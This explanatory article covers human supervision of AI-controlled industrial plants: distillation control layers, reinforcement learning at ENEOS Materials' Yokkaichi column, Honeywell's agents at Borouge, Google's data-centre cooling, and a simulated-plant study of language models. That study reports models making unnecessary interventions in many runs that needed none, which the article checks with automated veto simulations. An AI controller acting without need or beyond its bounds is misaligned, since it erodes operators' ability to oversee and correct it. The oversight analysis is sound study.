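# Human supervision of industrial plants that AI controls continuously

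## What does a plant operator do, and what changes when AI takes over the adjustments?

A process plant turns raw materials into fuels, chemicals, electricity or food by heating, mixing, separating and reacting them, usually around the clock. Automatic controls make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. An operator is the person in the control room responsible for running a unit. They watch the process on screens, make the corrections that the controls don't, and respond when something goes wrong. At some sites, an AI controller now makes those corrections too, as on a distillation column at a plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. An AI controller is a system that changes valves, or the targets of control loops, without a person approving each change. The operator is still responsible for the unit but has much less to do by hand.

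### The layers that run a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall steel tower that separates liquids by boiling point. Suppose one separates propane from butane. A heat exchanger at the bottom, the reboiler, drives vapour up the column. A condenser at the top turns that vapour back into liquid, which collects in a drum. Some of the liquid leaves as propane product, and the rest, the reflux, runs back down the column. Butane leaves at the bottom.

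*The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) lists five flows that a control system can adjust on such a column when the feed rate is fixed: the reflux, the vapour boiled up at the bottom, the vapour condensed at the top and the two products. Without adjustment, liquid builds up or runs out in the drum and at the base, and the pressure drifts. Even with both liquid levels and the pressure held steady, the boundary between light and heavy material gradually moves up or down the column until propane comes out of the bottom or butane out of the top.

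Feedback loops stop the drift. Each loop measures a temperature, pressure, level or flow, compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and adjusts one flow to bring the measurement back to the setpoint. In a common scheme, the loops adjust cooling to control the pressure, the two product flows to control the two liquid levels, and heat from the reboiler to control a temperature inside the tower. The reflux and the setpoints remain free to adjust. Of the setpoints, the temperature matters most for the purity of the products.

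Most of these loops use a formula that dates from the 1930s, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Seborg, in *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, gives its ideal form:

$$u(t) = \bar{u} + K_c\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(t')\,dt' + \tau_D\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the controller's output, say the opening of the steam valve, $\bar{u}$ is its normal value, and $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement. The bracket adds up the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing. An engineer tunes the loop with three numbers, $K_c$, $\tau_I$ and $\tau_D$. If $K_c$ is 2% of valve travel per degree and a column is three degrees too cold, the steam valve opens by another 6% of its travel at once, and further as the error persists, which anyone can check on paper. In the early 2000s Seborg estimated that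 85 to 95% of loops worked this way, with or without the derivative term. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) still describes PID as dominant at this layer.

A single control loop can correct one product while spoiling another. King's *Practical Process Control Part 10* illustrates this with a propane–butane column where neither product may contain more than 5% of the other. If the butane contains too much propane, adding heat corrects it but also drives butane up the column and contaminates the propane. More reflux then corrects the propane but sends some of it back down into the butane, which needs correcting again.

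Model predictive control (MPC) handles such interactions by computing the moves together. It relies on an explicit mathematical model of the unit, which engineers usually build by stepping each input on purpose and recording what the plant does. As Badgwell and Qin (2015), in the *Encyclopedia of Systems and Control*, explain, the program estimates where the process is heading, finds the best point at which it could settle given its limits and any targets the operator has entered, and plans a series of moves to get there. It makes only the first move, then starts the whole calculation again. They place MPC in a hierarchy where each layer acts more slowly than the one beneath it and covers more of the plant:

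| Layer | How often it runs | What it sets | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops (PID) | Several times a second | Valve positions | Usually none, only tuning numbers |
| Model predictive control | Once a minute | Loop setpoints on one unit | Linear, from plant tests |
| Real-time optimiser | Hourly | Targets for several units | Detailed physics, steady state |
| Planning and scheduling | Daily | Operating targets for the whole site | Simple, steady state |

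Most of the economic gain from controlling a plant comes from choosing good setpoints, the values that the control loops aim for. PID control keeps a plant steady, but a significant economic gain usually requires a further layer that optimises the setpoints (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019). Choosing setpoints is therefore an obvious use for an AI controller.

The loops run inside the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main computer system, which also draws the operator's screens and sounds the alarms. A small excursion past a limit may only put a message on the console. A serious one calls for a trip, an automatic emergency shutdown. A safety instrumented system carries out the trip with its own sensors, logic and valves, and its value depends on these being truly separate from the DCS. On the column, it might cut the heat to the reboiler if the pressure gets too high, whatever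 the DCS's setpoints are.

### The operator's work

*Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) describes shaded control rooms where people sit at several screens of pipes, valves and numbers, talk softly and occasionally change a value. In Kluge's account, the operator works on the "outer loop", for instance choosing the temperature a furnace should reach, while automatic feedback supplies the energy to reach it. A typical refinery shift has a shift leader, one person at the console and two to five field staff at the equipment.

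Much of the console work is making small corrections, because crude oils differ in composition and hot weather warms the equipment. The laboratory may analyse product samples only one to three times a day, so in between the operator infers purity from temperatures and flows. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2019) cites a 1993 estimate that operators of continuous processes take five or six actions an hour, each lasting one to four minutes. That is between five and twenty-four minutes of hands-on work an hour.

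Operators are busier in the remaining minutes than they look. Müller and Oehm describe monitoring as an active search in which experienced operators move between a small set of displays, note at shift handover which values may cause problems, and use the pressure drop across a filter to estimate, well before any alarm, when it will need cleaning. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people keep up this kind of monitoring once they have nothing to adjust.

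Start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade take more effort. A petrochemical plant may need hours or even days to start, and during that time many readings are outside their normal range for good reasons. An alarm that would signal danger in steady running may mean nothing during maintenance. The operator has to know which situation the plant is in to interpret the readings correctly.

Operators also have to handle upsets that nobody has seen before. One of Müller and Oehm's examples is a pump that makes an unusual noise, perhaps because bubbles are forming in the liquid and collapsing against the metal. The operator can test that idea by raising the level in the vessel upstream, if it has room. Slowing the pump or changing the mix of inflows would also work, but the first would reduce production and the second might ruin the product. The choice depends on more than one variable, and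 Kluge adds that production and safety often conflict, since taking a unit offline to find a fault reduces output and then requires an expensive restart.

The operator can't do this from the screens alone, either. The console shows only what somebody chose to measure, and instruments fail. Field staff check whether readings are true, take samples and hear when a pump is noisy. They can see wax building up on a valve long before the valve malfunctions enough to show in the control room.

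### Manual adjustment, advisory mode and autonomous mode

Suppose the feed to the column becomes richer in propane and the butane product moves towards its 5% limit. What the operator sees and does depends on who or what makes the adjustments.

Under manual adjustment, the feedback loops still run, and the operator chooses their setpoints. The screen shows a temperature trend and a laboratory result that may be hours old. The operator has to decide whether the drift is real or an instrument fault, how far to raise the temperature, and whether the propane is purer than it needs to be. After typing in a new setpoint, the operator waits to see whether the column responds as expected. This wait is useful because an odd response is a sign that something else is wrong.

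In advisory mode, the AI recommends a change and the operator decides whether to make it. For example, the screen might show a recommendation to raise the temperature setpoint by 0.8 degrees, along with a forecast of the result.

 

As *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it, the operator can accept, reject or modify such advice. The advice has no effect until a person acts. To judge it, the operator still needs an independent view of the column, because without one they can only agree.

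In autonomous mode, the AI makes the change itself while the operator watches and may stop it. By the time anyone looks, the AI may have moved the setpoint several times, and the butane may be back where it should be. The operator sees a steady product and perhaps a log of moves, and can decide only whether to leave the controller running. An operator who switches it off takes over a column in the middle of a correction. The same framework requires that people be able to fall back to lower levels of automation after a fault. For a column, this means the ordinary loops must still work and somebody must know what setpoints to give them.

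Writers on AI often say that the operator is "in the loop" in advisory mode, because each change needs a human decision, and "on the loop" in autonomous mode. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humanwashing* that "on the loop" usually means a person could intervene but does not have to. Writers use the terms loosely. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) links "on the loop" to checking and supervising a system, and "in the loop" to taking an active part in its decisions.

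Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for most AI. They trace it to the remote supervision of robots, where signals travel from sensor to controller to actuator and back. They object that decision systems contain no such circuit, so the phrase mainly makes them sound safe. A distillation column does contain one, but the complaint about sounding safe still applies, because neither phrase shows whether the operator has enough information or time. They suggest asking instead whether the machine waits for an instruction or acts unless someone halts it.

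How closely people can supervise an AI controller depends on how fast it acts. For energy systems, *A-CPES* (2026) matches the form of human control to the timescale of the decision. People can approve every day-ahead plan, and they can approve dispatch at checkpoints over minutes to hours. At seconds to minutes, they can only set operating limits and take over when the system goes outside them. If an operator had to approve every change by an AI controller that moved one setpoint a minute, a twelve-hour shift would require 720 approvals, and the later ones would probably get little thought.

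### What a learned controller changes

Operators were supervising automation long before AI. Automatic feedback spread in the 1920s and 1930s, and once air-pressure signals could travel long distances, companies moved the instruments into central control rooms and employed fewer people. The distributed control system (DCS) was introduced in 1975, and the first industrial uses of model-based control followed within a few years. These are all forms of conventional control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarizes the division of work under conventional control as engineers designing the logic offline while operators monitored it online.

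Many AI controllers get their logic through reinforcement learning instead. Engineers write a cost function that penalises, for example, distance from a target and energy use. A training program then tries control moves, often on a simulator, and adjusts a policy until the expected total cost is low. The policy maps the state of the plant to a control move and is often a neural network. It has no equivalent of the three tuning numbers that an engineer can read and change.

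Standard reinforcement learning also lacks some familiar guarantees. Bloor and colleagues note that it does not in itself ensure stability, or that a variable will settle exactly on its setpoint. Common methods for handling constraints satisfy them only in expectation, so a pressure limit can hold on average and still be exceeded on a particular night. Bloor and colleagues consider this insufficient for most engineering systems.

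Engineers can narrow the gap between AI and conventional control. Bloor and colleagues describe policies with the PID formula built into them, and designs where a learned policy sets the schedule while MPC beneath it enforces the limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to operating recipes that people can read, with results from a simulated polymerisation reactor. The difference in clarity is also partly one of degree, since Müller and Oehm report that operators often do not know when conventional automatic control stops being effective.

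The shift in authority seems harder to engineer away. For example, an operator may stay some distance below the 5% limit because the feed has been erratic or a sensor looks doubtful. Skogestad shows that this margin costs money, because the cheapest way to run a column always puts the more valuable product right at its purity limit. A policy trained to minimise cost will remove the margin unless the engineers give it a value in the training objective. In setting that value, they make the operator's judgement in advance for every night the controller runs, without knowing about the doubtful sensor.

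It also becomes harder for operators to predict what the controller will do. On a drawing of the conventional column, an operator can trace the temperature sensor to the steam valve and say which way the valve will move if the column cools. If a policy reads twenty measurements and changes three setpoints, the drawing shows what is connected but little about how the policy will change the setpoints. Engineers can test a fixed policy on as many plant states as they like, but not on the states nobody thought of, which the plant keeps an operator to handle.

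An AI controller may well hold a column steadier than people do. How does the plant's overall risk change if small upsets become rarer, but an operator who has not been making the adjustments must handle the failures that remain? What must that operator be able to see, understand and stop before watching the screens counts as oversight?

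## Where does AI already run part of a plant by itself?

AI controllers already run small parts of a few working sites. The best-documented one in a chemical plant has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022. During a pilot at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, an AI agent corrected abnormal conditions. Google put an AI in direct control of data-centre cooling in 2018. Nearly everything published about these three systems comes from companies that built, sold or bought them, so the reported results need careful reading.

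### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. (JSR Corporation owned the business until April 2022, and the earliest reports call it JSR.) A distillation column separates the butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat and steam together heat the column, and the plant saves money by using as much waste heat as it can. The liquid in the column must also stay near a target level, because swings in level can spoil the product. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbs both the heating and the liquid level.

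Two valves govern this balance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from the Japanese automation company that supplied the AI, plant staff recall that they tried to automate the valves and failed, with both the DCS and advanced process control (APC), the industry's name for model predictive control and similar software. Operators therefore moved the valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). That is about four rounds of adjustment an hour on one tower. By comparison, an older estimate put all of an operator's actions on a continuous process at five or six an hour.

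Yokogawa (2022) attributes the failure to known weaknesses of conventional control. PID loops work poorly when several outside disturbances occur at once. APC responds poorly when liquids vaporise rapidly, when the raw material changes a lot or when the machinery itself changes.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS Materials' production technology department, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the team had passed over processes that PID and APC already handled well. They chose the column because it still needed frequent operator action, had a clear objective and useful data, and affected quality and energy use enough to justify the effort. This made it a favourable case. Its success is good evidence that a learned controller can do a job that conventional control could not, but weaker evidence of how one would perform on other units.

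### How reinforcement learning makes a controller

In reinforcement learning, the program improves its policy by trying actions and measuring the score, called the reward, that each one produces. For this column, the state it reads would include the level, temperatures and flows, and an action might open one valve slightly and close the other. The reward works like a cost function with the sign reversed, so the program looks for the actions that produce the most reward over time.

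An example with invented numbers shows why the program has to look ahead. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the square of the level error (in per cent), minus the steam used (in tonnes an hour). The level is 1% above target and the column uses 3 tonnes of steam an hour. If the program leaves the valves alone, the reward is −1 − 3 = −4 at this step and −4 again at the next. If it cuts the steam to 2 tonnes an hour, the reward at this step rises to −1 − 2 = −3. But with less heat, less liquid boils off, so the level climbs to 3% above target and the reward at the next step is −9 − 2 = −11. Over the two steps, cutting the steam gives a total of −14, compared with −8 for leaving the valves alone.

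The reward formula determines which option the controller chooses in such cases. If the engineers had not squared the level error, both choices would have scored −8, and the formula would not have favored the steadier column. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, who worked on the Yokkaichi algorithm, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The companies' accounts do not include the formula they used.

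To look further ahead than two steps, many methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the next step, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible changes in the weather and the feed. Training starts with poor guesses for $Q$ and corrects them after each trial until the two sides of the equation are roughly equal. The finished controller can then pick the action with the highest value in each state. Engineers run the early trials on a simulator because they include very bad actions.

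The algorithm at Yokkaichi is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute developed in 2018. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*, using a simulated chemical plant. It is designed to handle the enormous number of possible states and actions that a plant's many sensors and valves create, when each simulated trial takes time.

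"Dynamic policy programming" limits how far the policy can change in one round of training. In simplified form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one now appears better by 1 unit of value. With $\eta = 0.1$, the probability of choosing that action rises only to about 52%. With $\eta = 5$, it rises to over 99%, so a few lucky trials could make the policy choose the worse action almost every time.

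The "kernel" is a measure of similarity. The program estimates the value of a state from similar states it has already tried, which helps it learn from fewer trials. But its estimates should be least reliable in conditions unlike any that the simulator produced. Yokogawa says only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

"Factorial" means that the program splits the choice of action into parts instead of listing every combination. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost ten million combinations, but only 50 separate moves. Two valves have just 25 combinations and 10 separate moves, so this feature probably mattered less at Yokkaichi than the other two.

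### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa had tested FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019, and on a simulation of an entire plant in 2020. The Yokkaichi project began that August with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers built a simulator of the column from its design information and operating data, and trained FKDPP on it.

Engineers then used plant records to check whether the resulting controller kept the process stable and what it would have done when past problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain or saw no clear energy benefit, they trained it again.

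For the next six months the AI worked in advisory mode, proposing valve settings that the operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, typed into the DCS. If they still made one round every 15 minutes, they had about 17,500 chances to compare the AI's choice with their own. Few other tests offer so many comparisons on the real equipment, at all hours, with a person deciding whether to apply each setting. Sakura said that the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

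Only then did the team connect the AI directly to the valves, with several limits around it:

- Fixed rules bounded what the AI could do.
- The existing DCS alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.
- The plant's safety systems remained in place.
- Operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS operation.
- The companies had planned beforehand how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

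Sakura summed up the principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". A reinforcement-learning controller may stay within a limit on average and still exceed it on a particular night. Separate safety systems partly address this worry because they could limit the consequences of a bad move.

### What the results amount to

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually and that no product missed its specification. Yokogawa wrote slightly more loosely at the time that "basically, no human intervention was required".

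A member of the production team told Yokogawa of getting several phone calls during those 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which had moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators were able to stop it themselves, but they called first. The 840 hours without a takeover therefore show that the column stayed within its limits, but not that the operators always agreed with the AI. They also don't show what the operators would have done if nobody had answered the phone.

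Staff now say they are comfortable with the controller and even learn from watching it. One of them pointed out that the AI can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. That may be why it performs better, but it also means that operators can no longer judge a move by whether they would have made it themselves.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026, Sakura was reporting more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model.

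The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the baseline is the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam that the column consumes. If level control accounted for a third of the total, for example, the column as a whole would have saved about 13%. The manual control in the comparison involved people making adjustments every 15 minutes, because no automatic controller had worked.

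The four-year record also needs qualifying, because engineers kept improving the controller. Yokogawa counts it as a sign of robustness that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. According to its customer story, however, a new and more stable version started work in April 2022, after engineers had studied how the first one behaved, and staff were building another when they were interviewed. An owner who installed such a system and left it alone could not count on the same result.

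The AI's job has also stayed small. It keeps the level within 5% of its target. The team would like to reach 2% and to try the method on the polymerisation plant downstream, though it expects that to be difficult. The column is still strong evidence that a learned controller can do one narrow, well-guarded job on a live chemical plant for years. However, all the accounts come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, so an independent audit would be useful.

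### Borouge and Experion Cognition

At Yokkaichi, the AI took over routine adjustments, while the American automation company Honeywell is trying to automate what operators do when something goes wrong. The petrochemical company Borouge announced in June 2025 that it would test Honeywell's technology at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, aiming to create the industry's first "AI-driven control room" (Borouge, 2025).

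*Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives the clearest account of what happened. An AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself, "with minimal operator oversight". Ford, who writes for Honeywell, describes this as closed-loop operation, so it counts as autonomous mode. But Ford doesn't name the variables the agent changed or the faults it corrected, and gives no figure for how often or how long it acted, so an outsider can't tell whether it handled a dangerous upset or a series of minor problems.

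The performance figures from Ruwais are estimates of what the technology might achieve. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* omits the word "potential" and presents the same three numbers as what the trial results indicated. To measure a 20% fall in downtime, Borouge would need to compare a long period under the AI with a similar period without it, because serious stoppages are rare and vary from year to year.

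The evidence for the warning time is stronger. In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product that grew out of this work, and reported that in several pilots it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before "alarm incidents". Honeywell does not attribute that average to Ruwais. Ford gives a similar figure, up to 10 minutes, for a related product at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Both figures are Honeywell's own measurements, and neither comes with a count of false warnings or missed alarms. The average also doesn't show how short the shortest warnings were. Whether ten minutes is long enough depends on the upset and on what the operator has to do about it.

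Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes three software agents in the product. The first looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while their readings still appear normal. The second uses machine learning on past data to spot unusual patterns across connected equipment. The third applies fixed rules to known conditions.

The sensor agent best illustrates what "acting by itself" can mean. Suppose a level sensor sticks at 50% while the vessel fills. Because 50% is a normal reading, no alarm sounds and the control loop makes no correction. An agent that compares the reading with the flows in and out could detect the mismatch. Experion Cognition can then automatically replace the faulty reading with a calculated value, which could prevent an overflow. But the control loop, and perhaps the operator, would be relying on a value that no instrument has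 measured.

Honeywell uses a small language model to turn a plant's written procedures into automated instructions. It does not use the model to generate new responses during an upset. Colin Hams, who manages the product, said the plant's own experts verify every situation before operators can use it. This restriction is sensible, but it limits the product to situations that somebody thought to write down. Using language models to reason about an upset as it unfolds is a separate, much more experimental idea.

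It isn't entirely clear from Honeywell's descriptions how much the operator decides. Jim Masso, who runs its process automation business, spoke of bringing "autonomous control rooms into production". Graeme Laycock, its user experience director, said in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026) that the software makes changes that the user has approved, and that users can pause it, review its plan and refuse. Laycock is describing advisory mode, but Hams also describes closed-loop action, so the product can apparently work in either mode. A plant that buys it still has to decide which actions need approval.

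There is a good argument for automating the response to upsets, because that is when help is most valuable. Hams said that an operator who can supervise hundreds of variables in steady running can actively follow only three to five during an abnormal event, when manual interventions rise from a few an hour to hundreds. But Honeywell also promotes the product as a way to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants. If a company uses it to give one person twice as much equipment to watch, the extra equipment will take up some of the attention that the software frees.

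News since August 2026 has been more cautious than the launch. Honeywell had planned to start selling Experion Cognition in the third quarter. In November its chief executive, Vimal Kapur, said that facilities such as refineries run themselves "maybe 95%" of the way and that people can no longer keep up with the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Kapur proposes more AI as the remedy, but in April he had predicted systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous".

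Restoring the Ruwais complex after Iranian attacks has been more urgent for Borouge than AI. MEED's *Borouge restores Ruwais complex after Iranian attacks* (2026) reported in August that the complex was back in operation. In November the company set a target of $100 million in value from AI and digital projects by 2027, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026). The target covers far more than one control room, so it gives little indication of how much authority the agent at Ruwais will get.

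### Google's data-centre cooling

Google had to choose between AI that advises operators and AI that controls equipment directly before either company did. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers in a data centre's cooling plant affect one another, like the flows in a distillation column. In 2016, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out.

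That took a lot of effort, and in 2018 Google let the AI act directly. DeepMind described the change in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then sent the data centre the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met a set of safety constraints.

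Several safeguards limited the AI's control of the cooling plant. The system estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence. Software in the cloud checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checked them again. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary automatic rules. Engineers also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the energy savings. Average savings still grew from about 12% to about 30% within months.

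Google and DeepMind later worked with the equipment maker Trane to apply the approach to commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two sites. These savings are smaller than those reported for data centres, but they come from buildings that Google did not design around its own software.

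Direct control has not become the default since then. In October 2026 Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, which places AI agents over a building's heating, cooling, power and security systems. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the product has an autonomous mode, but the company has not switched it on. Suresh Venkatarayalu, Honeywell's chief technology officer, expects people to stay in the loop for two to three years, after which customers will decide. During a trial at Nvidia's headquarters, the agents sorted real alarms from false ones, and operators could open each alarm and mark whether they agreed. The agents also identified possible energy savings of close to 10%, but the building has not yet achieved them.

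### What each system may do, and who takes over

The three systems differ in how much they may change and in what happens when somebody stops them.

| | ENEOS Materials column | Borouge pilot and Experion Cognition | Google data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may change | Two valves, within fixed rules | Pilot: corrections to abnormal situations, variables unspecified. Product: for example, replacing a faulty sensor reading | Settings of the cooling equipment, within operators' limits |
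| How often it acts | Continuous control, but the companies give no interval; operators had acted about every 15 minutes | When it detects a problem | Every five minutes |
| What the operator still does | Watches the column and can stop the AI | Product: reviews, allows or refuses actions; handles situations that experts have not prepared | Sets limits, watches and can leave AI control |
| How control returns | Operator stops the AI and goes back to ordinary DCS operation | Product: operator pauses the software; the existing control system remains underneath | Cooling plant switches to its ordinary automatic rules |

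The last row matters most to a person who has to intervene. At Google, an operator who lost confidence in the AI could hand the cooling to another automatic system, which would run it less efficiently. Stopping the AI therefore had little downside, so an operator could reasonably do it on a vague suspicion.

Honeywell's design has a similar advantage in principle, because it keeps the AI separate from the basic control system. Venkatarayalu said of the building agents, "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place." But an agent that steps in during an upset may hand back control when the process is already running abnormally. The basic control system will hold its setpoints if it can, and the operator has to work out what the agent changed and whether those setpoints still make sense.

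The Yokkaichi plant gave these two valves to the AI because the DCS and APC could not manage them, so returning to the DCS means that a person has to adjust them by hand. ENEOS Materials can stop the AI at any moment, but it then needs someone on shift who still knows how to balance the level against the waste heat and can do so every 15 minutes, perhaps during the same rainstorm that caused the trouble.

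## What happens when a language model handles upsets in a simulated plant?

Researchers have started to test a bolder use of language models than Honeywell's, in which the model works out what is wrong with a simulated plant and changes the controls itself. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this on a whole simulated plant and compared the models with conventional control. The models kept the plant running through almost every upset that shut it down under a stripped-down control system. But full conventional control kept it running through all of them and made more product. The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention.

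### The plant and what the models could change

The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel presented in 1990 to give academics a realistic industrial control problem. *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant* (Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues) describes its five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Gases react to form two liquid products, G and H. The separator splits the liquid from the unreacted gas, the compressor sends the gas back to the reactor, and the product leaves through the stripper. Because the gas is recycled, a disturbance in one unit reaches the others, sometimes hours later.

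The simulation is based on a real process and has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. It is unstable. *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, by Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, reports that the simulation can run for little more than three hours from its original starting point if nothing adjusts the valves. Reactor pressure is normally about 2,700 kPa, and the plant shuts down automatically at 3,000 kPa.

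Simple feedback loops keep the plant steady during normal operation. Engineers have designed two additions: composition trims, which adjust the feeds to keep the right mix of reactants in the reactor, and override loops, which cut production as the pressure approaches its limit. Alhazmi calls the system "full" with both on and "reduced" with both off. Real plants often run in something like the reduced state, because a composition analyser is out of service or somebody has left the advanced loops in manual.

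Every run with a language model began under reduced control. The model examined the plant when an alarm sounded, or every two hours if none did, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. It received a written summary of the plant's state and could try out ideas on a simulator. It then had to choose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action:

- change one of nine setpoints, such as the production rate, the reactor pressure or the level in a vessel
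- switch on the composition trims or the overrides, which then stayed on
- start one of four approved procedures: a 25% or 50% production cut, a reduction in pressure, or a move to the lowest stable production rate
- do nothing, or order a controlled shutdown.

The models could not move a valve directly. They worked in autonomous mode, but two automatic checks stood between each proposal and the plant.

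### The two checks

A static check used fixed rules to reject actions that were not on the list, setpoints outside their allowed range, steps that were too large, and changes that came too soon after the last one.

The other check was a forward simulation. It copied the exact state of the plant and ran the copy six hours ahead twice, once with the proposed action and once without. It vetoed an action that would cause a trip within those six hours if doing nothing would not, or that would bring a trip forward by more than six minutes. It also protected a margin below the pressure limit. If $M(a)$ is the smallest gap, in kPa, between the predicted pressure and the limit after action $a$, and $M(\varnothing)$ is the smallest gap after doing nothing, the check vetoed the action when

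$$M(a) < 25 \quad\text{and}\quad M(a) \le M(\varnothing) - 1.$$

Suppose the pressure would peak at 2,970 kPa if the model did nothing and at 2,980 kPa if it acted. Those peaks are 30 and 20 kPa below the pressure limit, so the check would veto the action. A similar rule protected a 3°C margin below the temperature limit.

Alhazmi set no such margin for vessel levels. Vessels are there to absorb swings in flow, so their levels could move freely as long as no trip appeared within six hours. The model could revise a rejected proposal once, and if the revision also failed, nothing changed.

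### Trips and production

Alhazmi used 13 scenarios. In five, reduced control would keep the plant within its limits for the full 48 hours, so the right decision was to do nothing. In another five, the plant always tripped on high reactor pressure under reduced control, but not under full control. The remaining three required a change in the proportion of G in the product that reduced control could not always achieve. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three patterns of measurement noise, making 39 runs for each system under test.

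The four model configurations were Claude Sonnet-5 at high and at low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The models were compared with reduced control, full conventional control and a scripted supervisor. The scripted supervisor was a table of nine alarm-response rules and had the same summary, actions and checks as the models.

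| System | Runs without a trip (of 39) | Mean production (m³) | Runs with unnecessary intervention (of 15) | Final diagnosis correct (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 24 | 754 | – | – |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 1,123 | – | – |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 961 | 4 | 3 |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 999 | 9 | 26 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 987 | 7 | 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 1,001 | 12 | 15 |
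| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 1,058 | 12 | 25 |

Full conventional control matched the best models on trips because its composition trims were on from the start. Four of the five dangerous scenarios began with a change in the composition of a feed. In one of them, under reduced control, the wrong mix of reactants drove the pressure to its limit about six hours into the run. Sonnet-5 at high effort prevented this by switching on the trims. It then cut production and changed the reactor level.

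Those precautions help explain why the models made 6 to 12% less product than full control. In the dangerous scenarios, Sonnet-5 at high effort fed the plant about 19% less reactant, but the average peak pressure was only 23 kPa lower. Engineers had tuned the conventional system for this plant, so it could run closer to the limit.

The models' success therefore depends a good deal on the plant's initial state. If a plant has merely left its advanced loops in manual, someone can switch them back on without a language model. Switching them on may not help if they are off because an analyser has failed, and none of the 13 scenarios included a failed sensor.

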